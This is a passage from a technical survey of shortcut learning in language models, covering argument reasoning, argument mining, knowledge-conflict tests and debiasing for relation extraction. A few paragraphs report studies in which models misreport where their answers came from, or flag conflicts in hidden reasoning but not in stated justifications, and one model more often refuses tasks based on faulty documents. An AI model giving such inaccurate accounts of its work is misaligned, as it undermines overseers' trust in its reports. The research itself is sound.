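BERT's best run got 71% right when it was given neither the claim nor the reason, and so had no argument to complete. Niven and Kao add the four points gained by including the reason and the two gained by including the claim, arrive at 77%, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. This addition is unsound because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. In the median runs, including either the reason or the claim lowers accuracy substantially. A model with the full input could also get its last six points by relating the claim to the reason,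 which none of the partial inputs allows.

A model could also choose some warrants from general knowledge. In one example, the correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, which is true, and the alternative is that they all do. However, such knowledge probably didn't help BERT much. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) joined the reason, each warrant and the claim into a passage and checked which of the two passages a model gave a higher probability. Without any training on the task, the large version of BERT gave the correct passage the higher probability only 47.7% of the time. This is a crude measure of knowledge, but it suggests that most of the 71% came from patterns in the training data.

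### Why the mirrored test set works

Niven and Kao removed the advantage of these cues by adding a copy of every test example. The copy has the opposite claim, so the other warrant becomes correct.

| | Original | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Anyone can avoid Google | Anyone can avoid Google |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines do not send users to Google | Rival search engines all send users to Google |
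| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send users to Google | Rival search engines do not send users to Google |

Write $C$ for the claim, $R$ for the reason, $W$ for the correct warrant and $A$ for the alternative. The dataset's design guarantees two inferences:

$$R \text{ and } W \rightarrow C \qquad\qquad R \text{ and } A \rightarrow \text{not } C$$

The second inference is the mirrored example, so nobody has to write new warrants. A model that ignores the claim receives effectively the same reason and the same two warrants in both examples, so it must choose the same warrant twice. It therefore gets exactly one of the two right, because $W$ is correct in the original and $A$ is correct in the mirrored example. Its accuracy over the whole set is 50%, however predictive its cues are.

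On the mirrored set, BERT models that didn't get the claim scored at most 50.2%. With the full input, BERT's best score fell from 77% on the original set to 53%, and its median was 50.5%. Rodrigues and colleagues reran six systems from the competition on the mirrored set. The winner's score fell from 71.4% to 50.0%, and none of the six scored above 55.5%.

The mirrored copies may also be harder for people. In the copy about Google, the reason by itself counts against the claim and supports it only when combined with the warrant. The usual human scores come from the original examples, so they aren't a fair target for the mirrored set.

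### Did BERT learn nothing?

Niven and Kao's result supports the conclusion that BERT, when fine-tuned on this dataset, made almost no use of the claim. This is narrower than their own conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". BERT had only 1,210 different training examples, and it could do well on them from the warrants alone. Niven and Kao published a correction saying that they had trained on the original claims, with no mirrored copies. The training data therefore contained little to show BERT that the same two warrants can require different answers.

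The model might have learned this from mirrored training data, but according to Niven and Kao, a model trained on negated claims scores above chance by using cues that combine the claim with the warrants. In the Google example, a model could choose the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant if it doesn't. This rule gets both versions right without using the reason. The mirrored set therefore detects models that ignore the claim but not models that ignore the reason. Detecting those would require pairs in which changing only the reason changes which warrant is correct.

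Habernal and colleagues had already added mirrored examples to the training data before BERT existed. After this training, their simpler networks scored at chance on the original test.

### Later models on the mirrored set

Some later models do far better than BERT. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models and tested them on the mirrored set. The scores below are averages of five runs. The last column shows the minimum share of pairs in which the model got both members right, calculated from its accuracy. If a model gets both members right in a share $b$ of the pairs, it gets at most one right in each of the others, so its accuracy $a$ is at most $b + (1-b)/2$. Therefore $b$ is at least $2a - 1$.

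| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both right, at least |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 81.5% | 63% |
| COMET (BART) | 79.0% | 58% |
| T5-large | 74.3% | 49% |
| BART-large | 65.5% | 31% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54.0% | 8% |

COMET is a version of BART trained further on a database of commonsense facts. RoBERTa-large has about as many parameters as the large BERT that Niven and Kao tested, and it must have used the claim in at least 63% of the pairs. A fine-tuned model of this size can therefore learn to use the claim. Even without any training on the task, RoBERTa-large scored 59.9% on the mirrored set in Zhou and colleagues' test.

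A model can use the claim without following the argument. Branco and colleagues found that models scored nearly as well on partial inputs as on the full input for this task. A model that doesn't see the claim can't beat 50% on the mirrored set, so the partial input that worked presumably kept the claim and left out the reason. If so, RoBERTa may have matched claims with warrants, perhaps through cues like the shared "not".

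No recent large language model appears to have a published score on the mirrored set, where choosing the true warrant every time would give only 50%. The closest evidence comes from the original test set. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) prompted models without fine-tuning them, and Llama-3.3-70B had a macro F1 of 86.5 with no examples and 90.8 with four. It can't have learned the dataset's statistical cues from so few examples, so the shortcut that Niven and Kao attribute to BERT is an unlikely explanation. But the dataset has been public for years and could have been in Llama's training data. Llama could also have picked the warrant that is true in the real world. The benchmark's task list gives the input as a claim and two warrants, with no mention of the reason. If the prompts do omit the reason, the high score means most of the questions can be answered without it.

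### Seventeen datasets

Each test so far uses one dataset. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) examined whether models trained on one dataset work on others. The task was to decide whether a sentence is an argument or part of one, such as a claim. They selected 17 of 52 published datasets, including student essays, medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets. They took 1,700 sentences from each, half of them arguments, and used 60% for training.

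The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and WRAP, which has extra pre-training meant to help it recognise arguments on new topics. Each was trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all 17. When training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best model's macro F1 averaged 79. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the best scores were below that average and 62% were below 65. Guessing would give about 50.

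Feger and colleagues then removed function words, linking words and punctuation, which left about half of each sentence. One essay sentence became "increase routes people transport easily". The best score on a model's own dataset fell by only 7 points on average, much less than would be expected if the models recognised arguments by words like "because" and "should". The table shows average macro F1 across datasets. "One dataset" covers all 289 combinations of training and test data, and "sixteen datasets" means training on all but the test dataset.

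| Model | One dataset, full text | One dataset, words removed | Sixteen datasets, full text | Sixteen datasets, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 61 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| BERT | 58 | 56 | 64 | 61 |
| RoBERTa | 57 | 57 | 65 | 62 |
| DistilBERT | 56 | 55 | 63 | 62 |

Feger and colleagues conclude that the three standard models often rely on topic words, which differ between arguments and other sentences within a dataset. This is plausible, but the word-removal test shows only that the remaining words are enough to classify many sentences. A model could use "because" when it is present and still classify the sentence correctly without it. Some of the remaining words are also evidence that a sentence is an argument, since "increase routes" sounds like a proposal.

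The models also transfer poorly because the datasets define arguments differently, as Feger and colleagues acknowledge. Some count any claim, while others require evidence or an inference, so a model that had learned one definition perfectly would still make "errors" under another. Having people label sentences from one dataset by another's guidelines would show how much of the drop comes from these differences. Training on sixteen datasets raised the averages by 5 to 8 points, but it also gave the models far more training sentences, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

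One dataset, AEC, reverses the pattern. It labels sentences from online debates as arguments if they contain one of five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" or "I agree that". The best model scored 96 on the full sentences, but no model scored above 59 with the markers removed. Because the markers define the correct label, relying on them becomes a shortcut only when the model is used to find arguments elsewhere. AEC's transfer scores were no higher than 63.

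## Large language models and text that contradicts what they know

A trained relation classifier learns shortcuts from its training set, as BERT may have done when it linked Bank of America with "no relation". A large language model can do the same task from a prompt without training on TACRED, so its shortcuts are more likely to come from pretraining. It has learned who founded Microsoft, so it could answer a question about Bill Gates and Microsoft without using the sentence in the prompt. Such answers are usually right, because most published sentences about famous people are true. To expose the shortcut, researchers give the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. They call this a *knowledge conflict*.

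### Replacing the answer in a passage

Most of these tests follow a procedure that *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla et al., 2021) introduced for trained models. The procedure takes questions whose answer is a name, date or number, and replaces that answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. A model passes if it answers "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in World War I. Unlike in EntRED, the replaced name is itself the answer, so the correct answer changes.

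Longpre and colleagues scored only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of edited passages for which it still gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute, the *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out all other answers. A model that answers "Germany" 20% of the time, "Taiwan" 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 20/70, or 29%.

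T5, a text-generating model, was fine-tuned in one version on general questions and in another on news questions, then tested on passages in which a substitute replaced the original answer. The version trained on general questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. The version trained on news returned to it in up to 75%. Original answers became more common relative to substitutes as model size rose from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The edits account for some of the errors, since human graders found the expected answer in 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

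The training setup also mattered. T5 was trained with only one retrieved passage per question, and that passage didn't always contain the answer, so the model could learn to answer without it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a reader trained with several passages per question had a memorization ratio below 3.6% on the same general questions.

### A version for relation extraction

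Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, extended the test to prompted models and to relation extraction. They took a pair of names from Re-TACRED and put it into another sentence with the same entity types but a different label. This context edit replaces the whole context. They kept only the pairs for which the model had given the original label when shown no sentence, so giving that label again for the new sentence suggests that the model answered from the names.

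Zhou and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, both long out of date. The plain prompt contains the sentence, the question and the possible answers. The *opinion-based* prompt presents the sentence as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They also tried adding up to 16 solved examples and an instruction to read the text. They took the examples either from the original data or from sentences edited in the same way as the test, and they call the edited ones counterfactual demonstrations.

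| Prompt | GPT-3.5 ratio | GPT-3.5 F1 | Llama-2 ratio | Llama-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.5 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 12.8 |
| Opinion and instruction | 15.9 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 11.8 |
| Plain, original examples | 20.6 | 83.3 | 69.4 | 9.4 |
| Plain, counterfactual examples | 14.8 | 83.9 | 16.2 | 38.9 |
| Opinion and instruction, counterfactual examples | 11.6 | 85.1 | 15.5 | 36.9 |

Even with the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the new label 73.9% of the time, so it used the sentence in most cases. The best prompt halved its memorization ratio. On question answering, the same combination lowered the ratio from 35.2% to 3.0%. Original examples raised the question-answering ratio to 53.3%, possibly because memory and passage agree in all of them, so a model can infer that memory is enough.

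The success of the opinion-based prompt suggests that GPT-3.5 had misinterpreted some of the questions. When a passage named Elon Musk as the CEO of Twitter, GPT-3.5 still answered "Jack Dorsey", who was CEO when its training data ended. "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" is a question about the world, so it is reasonable to answer it from prior knowledge. The opinion-based prompt asks what Bob thinks, which can be determined only from the passage.

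### "No relation" can look like memory

Llama-2's memorization ratio of 81.6% may overstate how much it relied on memory. A model that answers "no relation" to everything would have a ratio of 100% although it remembered nothing. From the names alone, it would be right about exactly those pairs whose original label is "no relation", so its test would contain only such pairs. Every new sentence would have some other label, and the model would get all of them wrong by giving the original answer.

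Llama-2's very low F1 could equally come from a habit of this kind or from reliance on memory, and the scores from Zhou and colleagues don't show which. Wang, Mo and colleagues reused the test on GPT-3.5 but removed every example with "no relation" as its old or new label, reasoning that a model can also use that label to decline to answer.

### A causal view of entity bias

Wang, Mo and colleagues wanted to weaken the influence of particular names without hiding what kind of entity they refer to. They start from a causal graph like CoRE's, with text $X$, entities $E$ and prediction $Y$, but average over names instead of subtracting a names-only prediction:

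$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_E P(Y \mid X, E)\, P(E)$$

The term $do(X)$ means that someone sets the text from outside. In effect, the formula puts many different names into the sentence and averages the predictions, giving common names more weight. Suppose the sentence is "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and the options are "founder" and "visitor". If a model gives "founder" a probability of 80% with Bill Gates but 10% with Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, the average over the three is 33%, and the answer changes to "visitor". (These probabilities are invented.)

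The case for the method rests on its scores rather than its causal argument. Wang, Mo and colleagues treat it as unimportant whether the names determine the text or the reverse, because both graphs fit the same observations. But the graphs differ under intervention. If the text determines the names, as in CoRE's graph, then setting the text also sets the names, leaving nothing to average over. The formula holds only if the names determine the text.

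For trained models, the method approximates the average inside the network. For every token in a name, it finds the three tokens with the most similar embeddings, trains the model on random points in the region between them, and uses the centre of that region at test time. This raised RoBERTa's F1 on EntRED from 62.3 to 68.0 and lowered it on TACRED only from 71.1 to 70.8. Masking the names during both training and testing gave 61.9 on EntRED and 61.4 on TACRED.

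Users of a commercial model can't reach its internal representations, so the version for GPT-3.5 works through the prompt:

1. It replaces the two names with the placeholders "subject_entity" and "object_entity".
2. It asks the model for two entities similar to each original.
3. It defines each placeholder in the prompt, for example by stating that the subject can be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs.
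4. It asks for the relation between the placeholders.

GPT-3.5 answered that Gates was the founder when the text contained the names, but answered "visitor" when placeholders replaced them. Over the whole test, the memorization ratio was up to 17.6 points lower with placeholders than with the best competing prompt.

When the researchers left out the definitions, the ratio dropped to zero, but F1 fell from 71.8 to 37.9. A model can't recall a fact about a name that isn't in its input, so a ratio of zero isn't evidence of careful reading. The fall in F1 is also consistent with earlier results that names carry useful information about entity types.

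### Disbelief or neglect

The sentence about Gates gives no reason for doubt, since he did found Microsoft and could also have visited one of its buildings. The Taiwan passage does, because the true answer is "Germany". A model might give that answer because it ignored the passage, or because it took the passage into account but rejected it as false, as many people would. In an extraction task, the user wants to know what the text states, whether or not it is true, but the question alone doesn't specify that.

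Changing the conditions can distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how four hypothetical models would respond. In the Torvia passage, one invented country, Velmar, declares war on another, Torvia, and the question asks whom Velmar fought. The Spain passage truthfully describes the American declaration of war in 1898, but the question is still about World War I.

| Model | Taiwan passage, "use only the passage" | Taiwan passage, "use your own knowledge" | Torvia passage | Spain passage, "use only the passage" |
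|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the passage | Germany | Germany | a guess | Germany |
| Reads it but doesn't believe it | Taiwan | Germany | Torvia | can't tell |
| Reads it but can't set memory aside | Germany | Germany | Torvia | Germany |
| Copies any name that fits | Taiwan | Taiwan | Torvia | Spain |

Given the Taiwan passage and no instruction, the first three models would all answer "Germany". The two instructions identify the disbelieving model, because only its answer follows them. Invented entities test whether a model can read such a passage when it has no answer to remember, but they also remove the conflict between the passage and the model's memory. An option to abstain tests whether the model can recognize that a passage doesn't contain the answer. This exposes the copier, which passes every other test of using the passage.

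Zhou and colleagues tested abstention with 113 questions about recent news, some paired with documents that don't answer them. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of the unanswerable questions. With the opinion-based prompt and an instruction, it did so for 87.8%, and it still answered every answerable question correctly. GPT-3.5 could therefore usually detect that the answer was missing, but it often gave an answer anyway when the prompt didn't make clear that it had to rely on the documents.

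### One false sentence, two instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran the comparison of instructions on five newer models. The test used 100 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a one-sentence false document. For example, one document names David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. One prompt told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the document's answer.

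| Model | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

The first three models behaved much like the disbelieving model in the previous table. They had evidently read the sentence, and they could ignore either source when asked. Llama and DeepSeek often repeated the document even when told not to. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini answered only 46% of a larger set of these questions correctly without a document, about as many as Llama (49%) and DeepSeek (40%).

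However, the document contains a single sentence with one possible answer, so a model that copies names would also score 100% in the first column. The result shows that the models don't ignore the text, but it doesn't show that they would find the right relation in a longer passage with several people.

Without either instruction, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the false sentence in 98% to 99% of cases, the opposite of T5's behaviour. For these models and such simple text, the greater risk is that they accept a false statement. Models followed the false sentence less often if they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best-known ones.

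*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that false passages override a model's knowledge more easily when the fact never changes than when it changes regularly. The opposite would be better, since a passage about a changing fact is more likely to be a genuine update.

With longer passages, slightly older models were more resistant to counterfactual text. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy on ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages, with accuracy on its factual version.

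| Model | Factual passages | Counterfactual passages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.8 | 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.2 | 36.0 |

GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version on the counterfactual passages, so general ability doesn't predict this score well. The gaps between factual and counterfactual scores also don't show whether a model read a counterfactual passage and rejected it or simply ignored it. A model can answer the factual questions from memory, so a high score on them doesn't prove that it read those passages.

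### Reasoning from a false premise

To answer the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to accept a false statement and combine it with something it knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in its thinking mode on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50%. When the premise agreed with what the models knew, accuracy was at least 90%. When it added something new, such as a claim that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they knew, both models scored close to 50%.

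The word "if" marks the premise as hypothetical, so disbelieving it would hardly justify a wrong answer. But the expected answers are open to dispute. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because deserts have cacti. Someone who accepts the premise could still answer no, since too much water kills a cactus. The standard prompt also included the instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which encourages models to use such knowledge. GPT-4o did no better with a second prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and left out that instruction.

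Yamin and colleagues used a language model to generate the chains of events behind the questions, and they report no human accuracy on those questions. Without that comparison, a model's score near 50% could be due to bad questions or bad reasoning.

### Tables with false facts

A table leaves less room for interpretation. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built ContraTable from a football database of players, clubs, countries and transfers. They made a second version with the same structure but false values, for example by swapping capitals between countries and stadiums between clubs. Each of the 214 questions exists for both versions. Lookup questions need one row of one table. Join questions connect several tables, for example to find the capital of a player's country. The third group also requires the model to find the relevant rows by sorting, counting or comparing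 dates.

The table shows accuracy on the original and the false data for five of the ten models.

| Model | Lookup | Joins | Sorting and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 |
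| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The prompt told the models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every lookup question correctly when the tables contained false values, so it can read such values and does repeat them. Its errors on harder questions are therefore unlikely to come from a general tendency to reject false data. They seem more likely to come from memorized facts entering the intermediate steps, which the model was not asked to write out. In support of this, Wang and Liu found that many of the explanations accompanying the answers cited real-world facts.

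Wang and Liu conclude that the gap between true and false data grows as the reasoning gets harder. In their scores, however, GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap widens at both steps. For most of the others, the gap is largest on joins and smaller on the hardest questions. Wang and Liu point out that weak models have little accuracy left to lose on the hardest questions. But Gemini's gap also shrinks slightly, from 6.3 to 5.4 points, although it gets almost 95% of the original questions right. Those gaps amount to only five questions out of 79 and four out of 74.

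Memory may not explain all the lost points. Wang and Liu didn't test the models without the tables or count how many wrong answers matched the real world. They also used GPT-4o to grade the responses. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how a language model can misgrade an answer when the reference contradicts its own knowledge. Such errors would create a gap even if a model answered every question correctly. Misgrading can't have been a large problem on simple facts, because the lookup scores were nearly perfect. Wang and Liu also checked a sample of the grades by hand.

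### True passages about something else

A passage can also mislead without containing anything false. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents 959 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct passage and two misleading ones. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One misleading passage, called *out-of-scope*, correctly gives the 2016 wage, while the other falsely gives that figure as the 2015 wage. Both lead to the same wrong answer. The five answer options include "insufficient information".

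The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer without a passage. The models switched to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time when given only the false passage, and 29.3% of the time when given only the out-of-scope passage. Among out-of-scope passages, errors were most common, at 73.6%, when the passage concerned a different entity with the same name. A model that takes the 2016 wage for the 2015 one makes the same kind of mistake as a classifier that assigns Ed's date of birth to John.

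In a separate request, the models recognised only 62.4% of the time that an out-of-scope passage did not apply. They still chose the wrong answer for 20.3% of the passages they had judged correctly. Adding the correct passage nearly eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one. The false passage still misled the models in 38.1% of cases when it came before the correct passage, but only in 3.9% when it came after.

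The earlier prompt hadn't told the models how to use the passages. Wang, Chu and colleagues then repeated the test, instructing the models to answer only from applicable text, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if it was missing or contradictory.

| Answer, given only the out-of-scope passage | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the question | 56.8% | 7.0% |
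| Misled by the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Insufficient information | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The models' ordinary accuracy fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, but they did better at following the instruction, because nothing in the passage answers the question and the right response is to abstain. The passages and models were the same in both runs, so a score on a test like this is hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

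The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models were given only the correct passage. When given both the correct and the false passage, they should have abstained, but they did so in only 44.5% of cases.

### Asking the model what it did

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, would point out that a document contradicted what they knew. They used questions that every model could reliably answer without a document, added one supporting a wrong option, and asked for a choice with a short justification. A language model judged that about a third of the justifications pointed out the conflict.

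All five models were much more likely to keep their own answer when they pointed out that it conflicted with the document. In those cases the model had clearly processed the document and rejected it, so the true answer doesn't mean it ignored the text. The more common failure was *silent adoption*, Luo and colleagues' term for giving the document's false answer without comment. In *flagged adoption*, the model notes the conflict but still follows the document.

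A missing remark is harder to interpret. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in the justification, while Claude mentioned it far more often in the justification than in the reasoning. Someone who reads only one of the two will miss conflicts that the model detected.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to do realistic tasks based on a faulty document, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Either response may suit someone writing a leaflet, but a system meant to record what documents state would record a fact the document doesn't state, or no fact at all.

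One could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what such a report depends on, using two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A model reads "The capital of France is Tokyo", answers "Tokyo", and then has to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". A language model stores intermediate results for every token in a cache and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the answer and before the question about its source.

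Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with an irrelevant one, never changed the report. The researchers then copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run, in which the model had given the same answer after reading a different document. The report then matched the other run every time, although the document and the words of the question and answer were unchanged. The report therefore depended on something the models had stored while answering, rather than on checking the answer against the document afterwards.

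This doesn't make the reports accurate. After reading "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and named the document as their source, but they would have given the same answer without it. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored information records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. They also analysed only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. However, shifting the stored values in the same direction during answering changed which source the two smaller models used. When the models were given a false document and told to rely on it, the shift made OLMo answer from memory in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%, compared with at most 4.1% for random shifts of the same size.

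## Training on edited examples

Classifiers that fail on edited sentences often pass once researchers add similar sentences to the training data. The original data may have lacked the examples the model needed, or the model may have learned a new shortcut that works on this kind of edit. If the model still fails after the extra training, it may need more examples or be unable to learn the task.

### Inoculation

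Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of retraining into a diagnostic method. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, continue its training on a small sample of a challenge set, and then test it on both ordinary and unseen challenge examples. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both. The original training data probably had a gap.
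- Neither score changes much. The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
- The score on ordinary examples falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because a cue predicts the label in only one of them.

They applied the method to older neural networks, using five sets of altered NLI examples and a reading-comprehension set called Adversarial SQuAD.

| Challenge set | What is difficult about it | Gap after retraining | Score on ordinary examples |
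|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | almost closed | kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | almost closed | kept |
| Spelling errors | misspelt words | little change | kept |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | little change | kept |
| Numerical reasoning | statements that compare numbers | closed | lower |
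| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading sentence at the end of the passage | about 60% closed | lower |

On the negation set, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one network. Liu and colleagues attribute the original failure to incomplete training data. But every hypothesis in the negation set ends with the same phrase, so the network only had to learn to ignore that phrase and may have learned nothing else about negation.

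The numerical set shows more clearly how a model can pass by learning a new shortcut. One network closed the gap after 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve more than 80% of the set. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". On Adversarial SQuAD, a model can learn to skip the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on statements about tables, where training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples raised its score on counterfactual tests but lowered it on the original ones.

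Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested whether a model that passes after training also succeeds on slightly different examples. They trained BERT on comparisons such as "My marriage lasted more than 7 years", which implies that it lasted more than 2. BERT started at 39.8% accuracy and seemed to master the task after about 10,000 examples. But when the training numbers were all between 30 and 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. The researchers suspect that BERT mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. Their result also makes a failed inoculation weaker evidence that the model itself is limited, since a few hundred examples would not have been enough here either.

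### Retraining on half of CRE

Rosenman and colleagues tried a version of inoculation on CRE, their set of sentences with several candidate pairs. They retrained their four classifiers on TACRED plus 5,504 CRE pairs, about half of the set, and tested them on the other half. The added pairs increased the size of TACRED's training set by 8%.

| Classifier | True pairs | False pairs | TACRED F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
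| SpanBERT | 89.5 → 85.7 | 41.6 → 83.4 | 70.8 → 71.0 |
| BERT | 68.4 → 86.1 | 63.7 → 72.7 | 67.5 → 69.9 |
| KnowBERT | 83.0 → 81.9 | 62.5 → 82.7 | 71.5 → 72.1 |
| RoBERTa | 85.4 → 83.4 | 68.0 → 82.6 | 71.3 → 70.8 |

The models were the same as before, so limits of the models did not cause most of their earlier errors on false pairs. The CRE pairs required them to check which entities a relation connects, which TACRED had seldom required. A general tendency to predict fewer relations can't explain the change either, at least for BERT, whose accuracy rose on both kinds of pair.

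SpanBERT's 42-point gain probably overstates the effect of the new training data. SpanBERT's errors had determined which sentences went into CRE, and any retrained SpanBERT would make somewhat different errors, so it might have done better on these false pairs even without the CRE examples. Retraining it on TACRED alone with a new random seed would show how much better. The other three classifiers gained 9 to 20 points on false pairs, which is a better estimate of the effect of the new data.

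The retraining doesn't rule out a new rule that works only on CRE, because the training and test halves come from the same selection procedure and cover the same relations. A classifier could have learned to accept only the person closest to the word "born". This rule works for Ed's sentence but fails on "Ed, who outlived his brother John, was born in 1561", where John is closer. A stricter experiment would leave some relations out of the training half, or use test sentences in which the closest person is the wrong one.

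### Training with replaced names

Modarressi and colleagues used CovEReD, their method for replacing names throughout a document, to make training data as well as test data. They trained RoBERTa-large on the original documents, the edited ones, or both, with the same number of training steps each time. Consistency is again the share of correctly extracted relations that the model still finds after the edit.

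| Training documents | Recall, original test | F1, original test | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 78.0 | 68.6 |
| Edited | 62.8 | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Both | 68.8 | 76.3 | 88.3 |

Training on both kinds of document raised consistency by almost 20 points and lowered F1 by only 1.7 points. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that training on the edited documents leads the model to rely on context.

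However, the researchers' hand check found no clear support in the text for about one in ten edited relations, so the new consistency scores are about as high as a careful reader's would be. The retrained models may now read the valid edits almost perfectly, or they may have learned from similar mistakes in the training documents to predict relations that the labels still list but the text no longer supports. The hand check is too small to show which. The score of 89.5 also covers fewer relations, because the model trained only on edited documents found fewer in the originals and may have missed the harder ones.

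He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, trained classifiers to give the same answer whatever the names. Their method, MixDebias, copies each training sentence with other names of the same types and adds a penalty if the prediction changes. If $P$ and $P'$ are the predicted probabilities for the two versions, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P') + D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, P)\right]$$

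$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On a version of TACRED's test set with replaced names, MixDebias raised LUKE's F1 from 44.4 to 62.4 and IRE's from 50.9 to 70.0, while their scores on the original test changed by less than a point. MixDebias also gives less weight to examples that the names make easy, but this contributes little, since LUKE scored 45.8 on replaced names without the divergence penalty.

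The replacement names came from the training set during training and from Wikidata in the test, so the classifiers hadn't just got used to the test names. But the penalty only discourages a classifier from relying on which names it sees. A classifier that used the event-plus-type heuristic would give the same answer to both versions of a sentence and incur no penalty. He and colleagues report no results on CRE or on context edits, which would show whether their classifiers also got better at using the context.

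### Compressing the names

Masking the names is a simpler way to stop a model from relying on them, but it also removes useful information. Mensah and colleagues found that it lowered LUKE's F1 on TACRED from 71.1 to 63.6. Their own method keeps part of each name and replaces the rest with controlled noise:

1. A small network converts the embedding $x$ of each token in a name into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
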